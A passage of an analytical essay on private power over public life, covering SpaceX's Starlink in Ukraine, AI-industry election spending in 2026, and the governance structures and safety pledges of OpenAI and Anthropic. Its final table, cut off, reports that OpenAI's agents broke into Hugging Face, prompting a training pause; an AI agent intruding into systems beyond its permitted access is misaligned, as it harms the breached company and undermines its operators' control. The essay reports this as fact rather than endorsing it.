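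By early 2026, Russian forces were also using Starlink, including on attack drones. Fedorov, by then defence minister, asked SpaceX to stop them. In February SpaceX began connecting only terminals on a list approved by the Ukrainian government. Russian units lost service, and so did some Ukrainians who had not registered in time. Ukrainian troops gained ground later that month, and the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought the block had probably helped them.

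| Decision | Who made it | Legal duty | Who could have overruled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to cover Crimea, September 2022 | Musk | US sanctions prohibited service without a permit | The US government, by issuing a permit and then ordering service |
| Kherson cut-off, about 30 September 2022 | Musk, according to Reuters's sources | No public law or contract required the cut-off or clearly prohibited it | Probably the US president, using emergency powers |
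| Pentagon contract, June 2023 | The Pentagon and SpaceX | The contract, whose terms are mostly secret | Congress, through the budget |
| List of approved terminals, February 2026 | Ukraine chose the terminals and SpaceX enforced the list | A Ukrainian government resolution and US sanctions on Russia | The US government, or SpaceX by ignoring the list |

### Could Washington have stopped him?

The US government had plenty of legal power over SpaceX. The company needs FCC licences for its radio frequencies and a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration for each type of launch, and agencies can end their contracts with it at any time. But cancelling a licence would have cut off Ukraine altogether. To restore coverage, a president would have needed to order SpaceX to provide it. The Defense Production Act might have allowed such an order, since it also covers military aid to other countries.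 The Communications Act of 1934 goes further and allows the president to take over radio stations after proclaiming a threat of war or a national emergency. Nobody has tested either law on satellites that serve a foreign army.

Reuters could not determine whether American officials spoke to Musk about the Kherson outage. They may have avoided a dispute with a supplier they needed, which would be an example of structural power. A former White House staffer said some senior officials shared Musk's fear of escalation, so they may also have agreed with him. Either way, Musk did not defy the government, and the president could probably have stopped him.

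Ukraine could not check Musk's power. It had no seat on SpaceX's board, no vote in American elections and no second network to switch to, and a lawsuit would have taken far longer than the battle. Musk's power was therefore concentrated in relation to Ukraine but not the United States. Ukraine was still much better off with Starlink, and the company supplied something no state had offered. But although the service was good on most days, the army still depended on Musk's goodwill, so Pettit's objection to the kind master applies.

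American state control would not have solved Ukraine's problem. In February 2025 Reuters reported that US negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink if Ukraine refused a deal over its minerals. Musk denied the report. If it is right, Ukraine faced the same threat from the elected US government as from Starlink's private owner, and Ukrainians had no vote over either.

A state that depends less on Starlink has more room to act. In August 2024 Brazil's supreme court froze Starlink's assets in the country because the social network X, which Musk also owned, had disobeyed court orders. Brazil eventually took $3.3 million from the two companies, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026). Starlink at first refused to block X for its Brazilian customers, then gave in. Brazil had many other internet providers and was not at war,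 so its court could risk losing Starlink.

### The quarrel with Trump

In June 2025 the American government and SpaceX threatened each other. Musk, who had spent heavily to help elect Donald Trump, attacked the president's main spending bill. Trump suggested ending the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk answered that SpaceX would retire Dragon, the spacecraft NASA relied on to take astronauts to the space station. He withdrew the threat within hours, but it had already alarmed NASA's lawyers, who considered whether it counted as notice that SpaceX was ending its contract.

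Trump did not carry out his threat either. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most too important to cancel. SpaceX carried out 11 of the 12 national security launches in 2025 and all five American missions to the space station, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). By May 2026, Musk was travelling to China in Trump's business delegation.

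Each side could have hurt the other badly, so the quarrel ended roughly in a draw. Since then, the balance of power has probably shifted towards SpaceX. Federal agencies provided about a fifth of its $18.7 billion revenue in 2025, or $3.7 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX took in $14.6 billion, more than half of it from AI and computing. Even if the agencies were paying at twice their 2025 rate, they would account for only about 13% of the quarter's total. SpaceX also warned investors that it might give its own satellites priority over additional government launches.

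Trump's threat is a problem for supporters of public control as well. He suggested cancelling the contracts during a political dispute, though SpaceX had not broken any rule. A government that can end a contract because the company's owner criticised a bill has a strong check on private power, but courts and legislatures do not supervise that check.

### What dependent governments did next

Some governments tried to get firmer promises. Lori Garver, a former deputy head of NASA, said the United States needed "contractual assurances" that Musk would not cut off its services. SpaceX told investors that governments might hesitate to rely on a service that geopolitics could interrupt. In March 2025, when Poland was paying about $50 million a year for Ukraine's terminals, Musk wrote that the Ukrainian front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off. After Poland's foreign minister said his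 country might look for another supplier, Musk promised never to turn Starlink off, but a public promise like this is hard to enforce.

Other customers backed away. Italy's talks on a secure communications deal worth about €1.5 billion had stalled by the spring of 2025. The Canadian province of Ontario cancelled a C$100 million Starlink contract in response to Trump's tariffs, so Musk lost business because of his closeness to the US government.

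Replacing Starlink is much harder than refusing to buy it. The satellite counts below are for July 2026 and come from AzerNEWS's *Starlink satellite fleet reaches 11,000 in orbit, Elon Musk says*, except the count for IRIS², the European Union's planned network.

| Network | Who controls it | Satellites in orbit | Main limit as an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink | SpaceX | 10,783 | – |
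| OneWeb | Eutelsat, partly owned by France and Britain | 654 | Far less capacity |
| Amazon's network | Amazon | 394 | Its original licence required 1,618 by the end of July |
| Qianfan | A Chinese state-backed company | 238 | Unacceptable to most Western armies |
| IRIS² | The EU, with three satellite companies | 0 of 348 planned | First launches due by 2029 |

OneWeb was the only one of these rivals already serving Ukraine in 2025, with German funding. In April of that year, Eutelsat said fewer than 1,000 of its terminals were in use there. The rivals also need rockets, and both OneWeb and Amazon have bought launches from SpaceX. OneWeb turned to SpaceX after Russia refused to launch its satellites in 2022. SpaceX has carried more than 80% of the mass launched into orbit worldwide each year since 2023, although much of that was its own satellites.

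The European Commission signed an agreement to build IRIS² on 7 August 2026. It added 66 satellites to the plan to serve defence, security and emergency services, according to ESA's *IRIS² reinforced and accelerated as implementation advances*. The budget has grown from €10.5–11 billion in December 2024 to about €15.6 billion, as Forrester reported in *Europe increases IRIS2 project size* (2026). Part of the money still has to come from the EU's next long-term budget and from individual countries. Poland has committed €656 million and Hungary €500 million, and Spain plans to invest €1.6–2 billion, according to Pala's *EU moves IRIS2 satellite project into full-scale deployment* (2026).

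Private investors also have influence over IRIS². The satellite company SES cut its maximum contribution from €1.8 billion to €1.35 billion and expects a return of at least 10%, its usual minimum. Eutelsat is investing about €3.39 billion after losing €457 million in its last financial year. The EU will therefore have to keep these companies willing to invest. But no single owner could switch off the network, and the 66 added satellites will carry only government traffic.

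IRIS² will be far smaller than Starlink, but its size matters less for military messages than for household internet. It would give European governments a network that neither Musk nor an American president could switch off. The members so far are the EU countries, Norway and Iceland. Unless Ukraine joins, it would again be relying on a network that other people control.

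## AI companies' money in the 2026 US elections

Musk had power over Ukraine because its army needed his satellites. In 2026, when Americans elected the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, AI companies and their investors sought power in a more familiar way, by spending money on elections. Groups they funded spent roughly $80–120 million, depending on the count, while Congress was working on its first broad AI law.

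### What earlier research found

Companies give far less than they would if $1 million in donations reliably bought a law worth $100 million. In that case, they would keep giving until the returns fell to an ordinary level. *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) concluded that donating is mostly a way of taking part in politics rather than of buying policy. Most of the money came from individuals, and as a share of the economy it had probably fallen over a century. Only about a quarter of earlier studies supported the idea that donations buy votes in Congress. The paper's own analysis found little relationship between donations and votes after accounting for the lasting views of each legislator and district. Those views can attract donations, as when an oil company gives to a senator because he already supports drilling.

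Their study predates the Supreme Court's 2010 ruling that companies may spend unlimited sums on election advertising. It also looked at how legislators voted, and a donor may have more influence over which bills come to a vote.

In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached the gloomier conclusion that middle-income people's views made almost no difference to policy, after accounting for the views of the affluent and of interest groups. They compared opinion surveys with 1,779 policy changes proposed from 1981 to 2002. When four in five affluent people supported a change, the government adopted it about 45% of the time, compared with 18% when only one in five did. Critics replied that middle-income and affluent people agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. The study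 provides little evidence about billionaires, because its "affluent" people were at the 90th percentile of income and it did not measure donations.

The economists Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti studied mergers between American companies from 1999 to 2017 and found that lobbying rose considerably after a merger and stayed higher. The evidence on campaign donations was weaker. These findings fit the first half of Zingales's circle, in which companies use market power to buy political influence. But a company can spend more on lobbying without getting what it wants.

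### The two networks

Both AI networks work mainly through *super PACs*, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on election advertising if they don't give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Super PACs have to name their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but each network also has a nonprofit, which generally doesn't. When a nonprofit gives money to a super PAC, the public filing lists only the nonprofit. One of Public First's super PACs received nearly $10 million this way in one quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

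Leading the Future began in August 2025 with money from investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, led by former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, formed some months later to oppose it. The spending and results in the table come from Bloomberg, as republished by NDTV Profit. Two of the races Leading the Future had entered were still undecided when Bloomberg reported them.

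| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | One light national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stricter rules, with state laws left in place unless Congress passes strong ones |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, $25m each; Brockman and his wife, at least $25m | Anthropic, at least $20m, but not for election spending |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
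| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Spending | At least $54m | More than $63m, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Anthropic announced its $20 million gift to Public First Action in February 2026. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later reported that half of the $80 million the nonprofit had raised came from Anthropic. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own to one of the super PACs. The condition may matter less than it seems, because if the nonprofit already planned to spend $20 million on educating the public, a restricted gift frees $20 million from other donors for campaigns. Outsiders can't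 easily check this, because Public First Action, whose network wants AI companies to be more transparent, doesn't publish a list of its donors.

The networks disagree less than their advertisements suggest. Both want some rules, including protections for children online. Carson told CNBC that he could accept a federal law overriding state laws if it were comprehensive enough (*What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections*, 2026). Leading the Future supported the final version of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, after Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties.

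### Why the totals differ

Bloomberg's two figures add up to at least $117 million. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker by the writer Molly White, counted only $79 million from all AI super PACs in House and Senate races (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The difference is probably spending on state races, issue advertisements and the groups' running costs. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the race for governor of Florida.

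The sources agree more closely on when the groups spent their money. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of FEC records for The Intercept, found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, the elections in which parties choose their candidates. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reported that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, and Public First $1.1 million. Leading the Future's final general-election spending was about $10 million, still mostly on safe seats.

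### Alex Bores in New York

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's state assembly, co-sponsored the RAISE Act. When he ran for an open congressional seat in Manhattan, Leading the Future chose him as its first target. In one of its first advertisements, it claimed that groups funded by the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried were backing Bores. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* called the claim inaccurate.

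Bores lost the primary in June 2026 to another assembly member, Micah Lasher. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher had 39.1% and Bores 35%. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, but Public First spent about $15 million for him. The crypto investor Chris Larsen spent another $3.3 million supporting Bores, according to NPR's reporting in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). The technology money spent for Bores was therefore more than twice the amount spent against him. Lasher also had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman, and a super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent a reported $10 million on his campaign.

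The attack may have helped Bores. Weigel wrote in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (2025) that Bores was far from the lead when the group attacked him. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores's earlier support was in single digits. But little-known candidates often gain support as a primary approaches, and Public First might have spent much less on him without the attack.

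The result did little to advance Leading the Future's policy goals, because Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on new data centres. The race also cost the group a planned second gift of $25 million from Brockman, who dropped it after many OpenAI employees objected.

### Darline Graham in South Carolina

The industry's largest bet on a competitive general-election race was on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Bloomberg counted $4.1 million of support from Leading the Future's network. Stan's figure is $4.8 million, which includes money from a new super PAC, Building the Future. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes that PAC as closely linked to Leading the Future's network. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost with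 46.5% of the vote.

Carson said the defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you". Voters approved limits on data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that day. But Republicans lost across the country, and voters were also angry about the cost of living and a war in Iran. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections.

Much of the money arrived in the last weeks because Graham was already in trouble, so the result is not evidence that the money hurt her. When donors try to rescue struggling candidates, their spending correlates with defeat even if it wins votes.

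### Why win rates say little

Backing safe candidates, by contrast, makes a group's spending look more effective than it is. Suppose a group supports 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning without its help, and eight who each have a 50% chance. It can expect 42 winners (38 + 4) even if its money has no effect. Leading the Future had 41 winners out of 48. Its candidates included Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, whom Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* described as frontrunners in Senate primaries. Public First's lower success rate is no better as evidence of what spending achieves, since it chose a different set of races.

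In the 1990s, the economist Steven Levitt made a fairer comparison by studying House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. He found that extra campaign spending hardly changed the result. Spending may matter more in primaries, because voters can't rely on party labels and often know little about the candidates. In a safe seat, the primary also largely decides who goes to Congress. Leading the Future said it concentrated on primaries because it could do more there to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. In Illinois, Melissa Bean won her primary with over $1.1 million in support from the group, but Jesse Jackson Jr. lost his despite $1.4 million.

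Spending on a sure winner can still buy goodwill, or at least a meeting, but it doesn't guarantee agreement. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future supported for governor of Florida, came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose.

### Looking for deterrence

White thinks the groups mainly wanted to warn other candidates who might support strict AI rules. If such a threat worked perfectly, a group would rarely have to carry it out, and the evidence would be bills that legislators decided not to propose.

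Researchers could look for this by following the same legislators before and after November 2025, when Leading the Future targeted Bores. They would compare those who faced a risky primary with those who were retiring and had no election to lose. If the threat worked, the legislators at risk would sponsor fewer or weaker AI bills than before, while the retiring ones would not. Researchers would also have to account for other reasons to back down, such as pressure from a party leader.

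Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, withdrew an AI transparency bill in 2026 after the White House had pressed him to drop it. He then campaigned against AI money, won a seat in the state senate and planned to bring the bill back.

There are few signs that the message frightened Congress as a whole. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that, after the election, more than two dozen House members from both parties had joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote major state AI laws, won House seats with Public First's help. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cites one exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. A legislator who knows this has to weigh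 the risk of a hostile advertising campaign against the risk of angering voters. The message could still deter state legislators, because a few hundred thousand dollars can buy most of the advertising in a state race and there is less press coverage.

### Musk and the crypto industry

Other technology spending was much larger and did no better. Musk spent more than $445 million, including $205 million in Texas on a Republican Senate candidate who lost, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. The New York Times put his total at $474 million, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Humiliated as $500M Midterm Gamble Backfires*. Even the higher figure was only about 0.05% of his estimated wealth, equivalent to $105 for a household with $200,000, so he could afford to spend as much on many more elections.

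The AI groups had modelled themselves on Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the crypto industry. In 2024 Fairshake spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry, and he lost his seat. The following year Congress passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, a type of digital currency. In 2026 crypto donors spent $64 million to stop Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won. His opponent and the national mood had changed, and the larger sum did not make up for those changes. The two results don't prove that the money had no effect in either year.

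AI companies may also struggle to repeat the crypto industry's success with the stablecoin law. Weigel noted that only a small minority of Americans own crypto, while anger about AI was spreading quickly in both parties. Pepper Culpepper has argued that business usually gets its way in "quiet politics", on technical subjects that voters ignore. Leading the Future probably drew more public attention to AI by spending so heavily against Bores.

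Some donors have reconsidered. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to Leading the Future's super PAC, said in October that he would not give again. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future had about $20 million left and planned to take part in the 2028 elections.

### The fight over state laws

The networks disagreed mainly over *pre-emption*, in which federal law overrides state law. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and passed 131, according to an industry association. Companies want one set of rules for the whole country. Their opponents think states should be free to act while Congress delays.

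A federal law can set a ceiling or a floor for state rules. Suppose it gives developers 15 days to report an accident and a state allows only three. Companies can ignore the state's deadline if the federal law is a ceiling, but they have to meet it if the law is a floor, which overrides only weaker state rules.

| Date | Attempt to limit state AI laws | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI rules in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
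| November 2025 | New Republican proposal in Congress | Failed |
| December 2025 | Executive order to challenge state laws in court and withhold some broadband funds | In force, but cannot repeal a state law |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, which would limit state rules for the largest developers | Democratic author rewriting it as a floor |

The 99–1 vote came a month before Leading the Future was formed, and *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) lists it among the industry's setbacks. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports the next attempt. By June 2026, preemption had some Democratic support. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House draft that would have overridden state laws for that period.

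Campaign money may have helped cause this, but the draft also offered Democrats federal rules for AI developers in return. The FRONTIER Act followed, and one of its two authors, the Republican Jay Obernolte, had received Leading the Future's support in his primary. The group described him as a proven champion on AI, so it was backing someone who already agreed with it.

Democrats then won both chambers of Congress, which moved policy the other way. On 19 November the bill's other author, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed replacing its limit on state laws with a federal minimum that states could exceed. Lau and colleagues cite a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Her party has 56 senators, so she would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most laws require, and Trump could still veto the bill.

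Bloomberg pointed out that blocking a law is easier than passing one, which usually favours an industry that wants to avoid regulation. On pre-emption, this difficulty works against the companies, because state laws stand unless Congress acts. At a debate on 1 December, Fiefia opposed even a three-year limit on the states, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, answered that conflicting state rules would be hardest on small businesses.

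The industry did better outside Congress. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a milder one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's criticism that the new law drops "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have influenced legislators more than any super PAC did, though some legislators had wanted to change the law before xAI sued.

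### Lobbying

OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million on lobbying Congress in 2025, according to the campaign finance group Issue One, about as much as Leading the Future spent on the whole midterm campaign. The companies lobby every year, regardless of who wins elections. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.56 million, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $1.02 million. These totals cover every subject the companies lobbied on, and federal reports exclude state lobbying.

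Nvidia's experience suggests that access to the president can matter more than election spending. The company has no political committee of its own, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, built a close relationship with Trump and lobbied for months to sell advanced chips to China. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Huang's access thus changed national policy in a way that neither AI network has managed with its advertisements. The benefit to Nvidia has been limited so far. No approved chips had been shipped by May 2026, Nvidia later halted the shipments, and members of both parties now want a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China.

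### Paying for both sides

White told NPR that the conflict between the two networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Both companies have commercial reasons for their positions. OpenAI's investors would save money under lighter rules, and Anthropic, which markets itself as the careful developer, could gain from rules that its rivals find harder to meet.

In one way this rivalry checks power, much as Madison hoped ambitious officials would restrain each other. When Leading the Future attacked Bores, another rich group defended him. But both networks chose which candidates to help, and both promote AI. Public First asks for transparency from developers, limits on chip exports and protection for state laws, none of which would stop companies from building more powerful systems. No group with similar funds represented voters who wanted to stop them. In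 Michigan, William Lawrence called for a pause on AI development and still won a House seat.

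## OpenAI and Anthropic: companies that promise to restrain themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they would hold back a dangerous model even if no law required it. Each wrote a public purpose into its founding documents and gave people without a financial stake some power over the business. North and Weingast asked who could make a king keep his promises, and the same question applies to these companies.

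### A charity in charge of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Donations could not pay for the computing power it wanted, so in 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission, not to investors. OpenAI also capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

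Investors who put in $10 billion under that cap could receive at most $1 trillion. If the business eventually paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get $4 trillion, but if it paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would get nothing. The cap left investors the ordinary gains from a high-variance bet and reserved the extreme gains for the public purpose.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Fortune (2026) lists safety concerns among the reported reasons. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety, had caused the dismissal.

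OpenAI's board clearly had the legal power to dismiss Altman. But Microsoft, the company's main investor, offered to hire him and anyone who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, many of them owned shares in the company, which was worth more than $80 billion, and the crisis put that value at risk. Altman returned after five days. Only one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him stayed on the board.

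Acemoglu and Robinson would say that the directors had *de jure* power and the staff had *de facto* power. The directors could remove Altman, but they couldn't make the engineers work for his replacement. One director, Helen Toner, reportedly told executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. But the directors might have achieved little by refusing to back down, because the staff would probably have continued the same research at Microsoft, with no charity in control.

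Fortune compares OpenAI with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which kept an independent board to protect its social mission after Unilever bought it. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and seven American states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in response. The law professor Jesse Fried complained that the independent directors could do whatever they liked and "couldn’t easily be removed". The next year Unilever bypassed the board by selling the Israeli business to a local company. The board was therefore hard to hold to account but still unable to enforce its decision.

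### What two attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. A charity can't simply give up its assets, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California had the authority to object. Former employees and other charities urged them to object. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and it completed a revised plan that October.

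The business became a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The caps on returns ended. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a right to more if the company's value rises enough. In the simplified example, a 26% stake would give the foundation less of the $5 trillion payout than it would have received under the caps ($1.3 trillion instead of $4 trillion), but more of the $500 billion payout ($130 billion instead of nothing).

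In return for not opposing the plan, the attorneys general obtained several commitments:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- A Foundation committee can stop the release of a model, and its chair may not sit on the company's board.
- Delaware's attorney general receives advance notice of major changes to governance.

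Voters elect both attorneys general, who can go to court to enforce OpenAI's promises. But they can act only on problems they learn about, and the Foundation may not be vigilant in finding and reporting them. When the plan took effect, all of the company's directors also sat on the Foundation's board, so the board was largely supervising its own members.

Private citizens can rarely enforce a charity's purpose. Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, tried by suing its leaders, whom he accused of betraying the charity. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise. Musk was also an awkward representative of the public because he owned a competing AI company.

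### Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's charter, but they chose a different design for their own company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that customers and suppliers can negotiate over the harm a company might do them, but the general public can't. Company law also lets only shareholders elect, remove and sue directors. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, but this status only allows directors to weigh the public interest and gives them no strong reason to do so.

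Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, created in 2023, was supposed to give the company a reason to restrain itself. The Trust holds a special class of share that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the Trust would elect one of the five directors at first and eventually three. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees, who would serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Trustees cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, though the company pays them hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

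The trustees can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They would have to appoint directors willing to do it. They generally have no vote on other shareholder matters, and Anthropic does not expect them to intervene in its ordinary commercial strategy.

Outsiders have long suspected that even these powers might be weaker than they look. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned in 2024 that the unpublished agreement behind the Trust could leave it without real power, even if nobody intended that. Anthropic had disclosed a "failsafe" that allows large majorities of shareholders to change the Trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of the charter before the stock-market listing, was somewhat reassuring, because changing the charter's rules on the Trust also required 75%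 of the board. On a board of seven that meant six votes, so any two directors loyal to the Trust could have blocked a change.

The same analysis quotes a statement that the Trust can be enforced by the company and by groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The Trust exists to protect people outside the company, but the statement gives them no right to enforce it.

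The Trust has also been slow to fill its seats. Two of the original trustees, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, left within a year, and the Trust did not replace them promptly. Weinberg and Pau (2026) report in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that the Trust was down to three members in August 2026, after Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee, but a rule against owning shares does not cover that interest. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

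### What the listing changed

Before the listing in November 2026, the founders had no extra votes. Now a majority of the seven founders decides how to cast the 50.1% of the vote that comes with their special share. Each also has about 1.6% of the total vote through ordinary shares, according to Financial Express, so together they can cast about 61%. The Trust still elects most of the board, but the founders can decide who gets the remaining seats.

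The Trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it is exempt from some requirements for independent directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. Once most of the founders have left, their special share will disappear. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

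During OpenAI's crisis, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors that the same thing could not happen at his company. But in one respect, Anthropic's listing has made it easier for staff to override the company's overseers, because Anthropic created a class of shares that gives employees votes on limited matters. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to bring Altman back. If Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, Anthropic's founders and staff could together legally overrule the Trust. This could be useful if the trustees were careless and the staff were not, but it makes the Trust a weak check on founders whom the staff admire.

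The founders' votes also protect them from investors who want more caution. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta, whose founder controls most of the votes, spent years resisting shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety.

Anthropic's listing gave thousands of shareholders one new power, the right to sue the company for failing to balance its duties as a public benefit corporation. Delaware law limits that right to investors who own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth. At Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% would cost $30 billion. But judges will accept almost any informed decision by directors who have no personal interest in it, and people who own no shares still can't sue on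 this ground.

| | OpenAI, since October 2025 | Anthropic, since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can dismiss the chief executive? | The company's board | The company's board |
| Who chooses that board? | The Foundation | The Trust for most seats; shareholders, led by the founders, for the rest |
| Who chooses the guardians? | The Foundation's own board | The trustees |
| Who can weaken the rules? | The two boards, after notice to Delaware's attorney general | The founders and employees together, by Mowshowitz's reading |
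| Which outsiders can enforce them? | Two elected attorneys general | Shareholders |

Of the two companies' guardians, only OpenAI's have openly fought management, and they lost. But OpenAI's structure now includes some democratic control, because the company grew out of a charity and charities answer to public officials. Anthropic's guardians are more separate from management, but they answer mainly to one another.

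### A pledge that did not last

In September 2023, when Anthropic was worth about $4 billion, it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. If the models improved faster than the safeguards, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training". According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, employees told one critic more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to his mast.

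Anthropic began to loosen its commitments well before it dropped the pledge. It had promised to define its fourth safety level, including tests for early warning signs, before it reached the third. It applied third-level protections to Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, because its tests suggested that the model might help a novice make a biological weapon. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the promised tests were missing. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and that the current version did say which capabilities would trigger the fourth level. By that account, it broke no rule then in force.

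In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy again and dropped the unconditional pledge. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping would help nobody while others carried on. His reasoning is similar to that in the model of a race by Armstrong's team. But competitors are rarely far behind, so Anthropic would not have to pause in the situation it is most likely to face.

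### The pauses of 2026

Both companies nevertheless held back work later that year.

| When | What the company held back | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run | Its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face |
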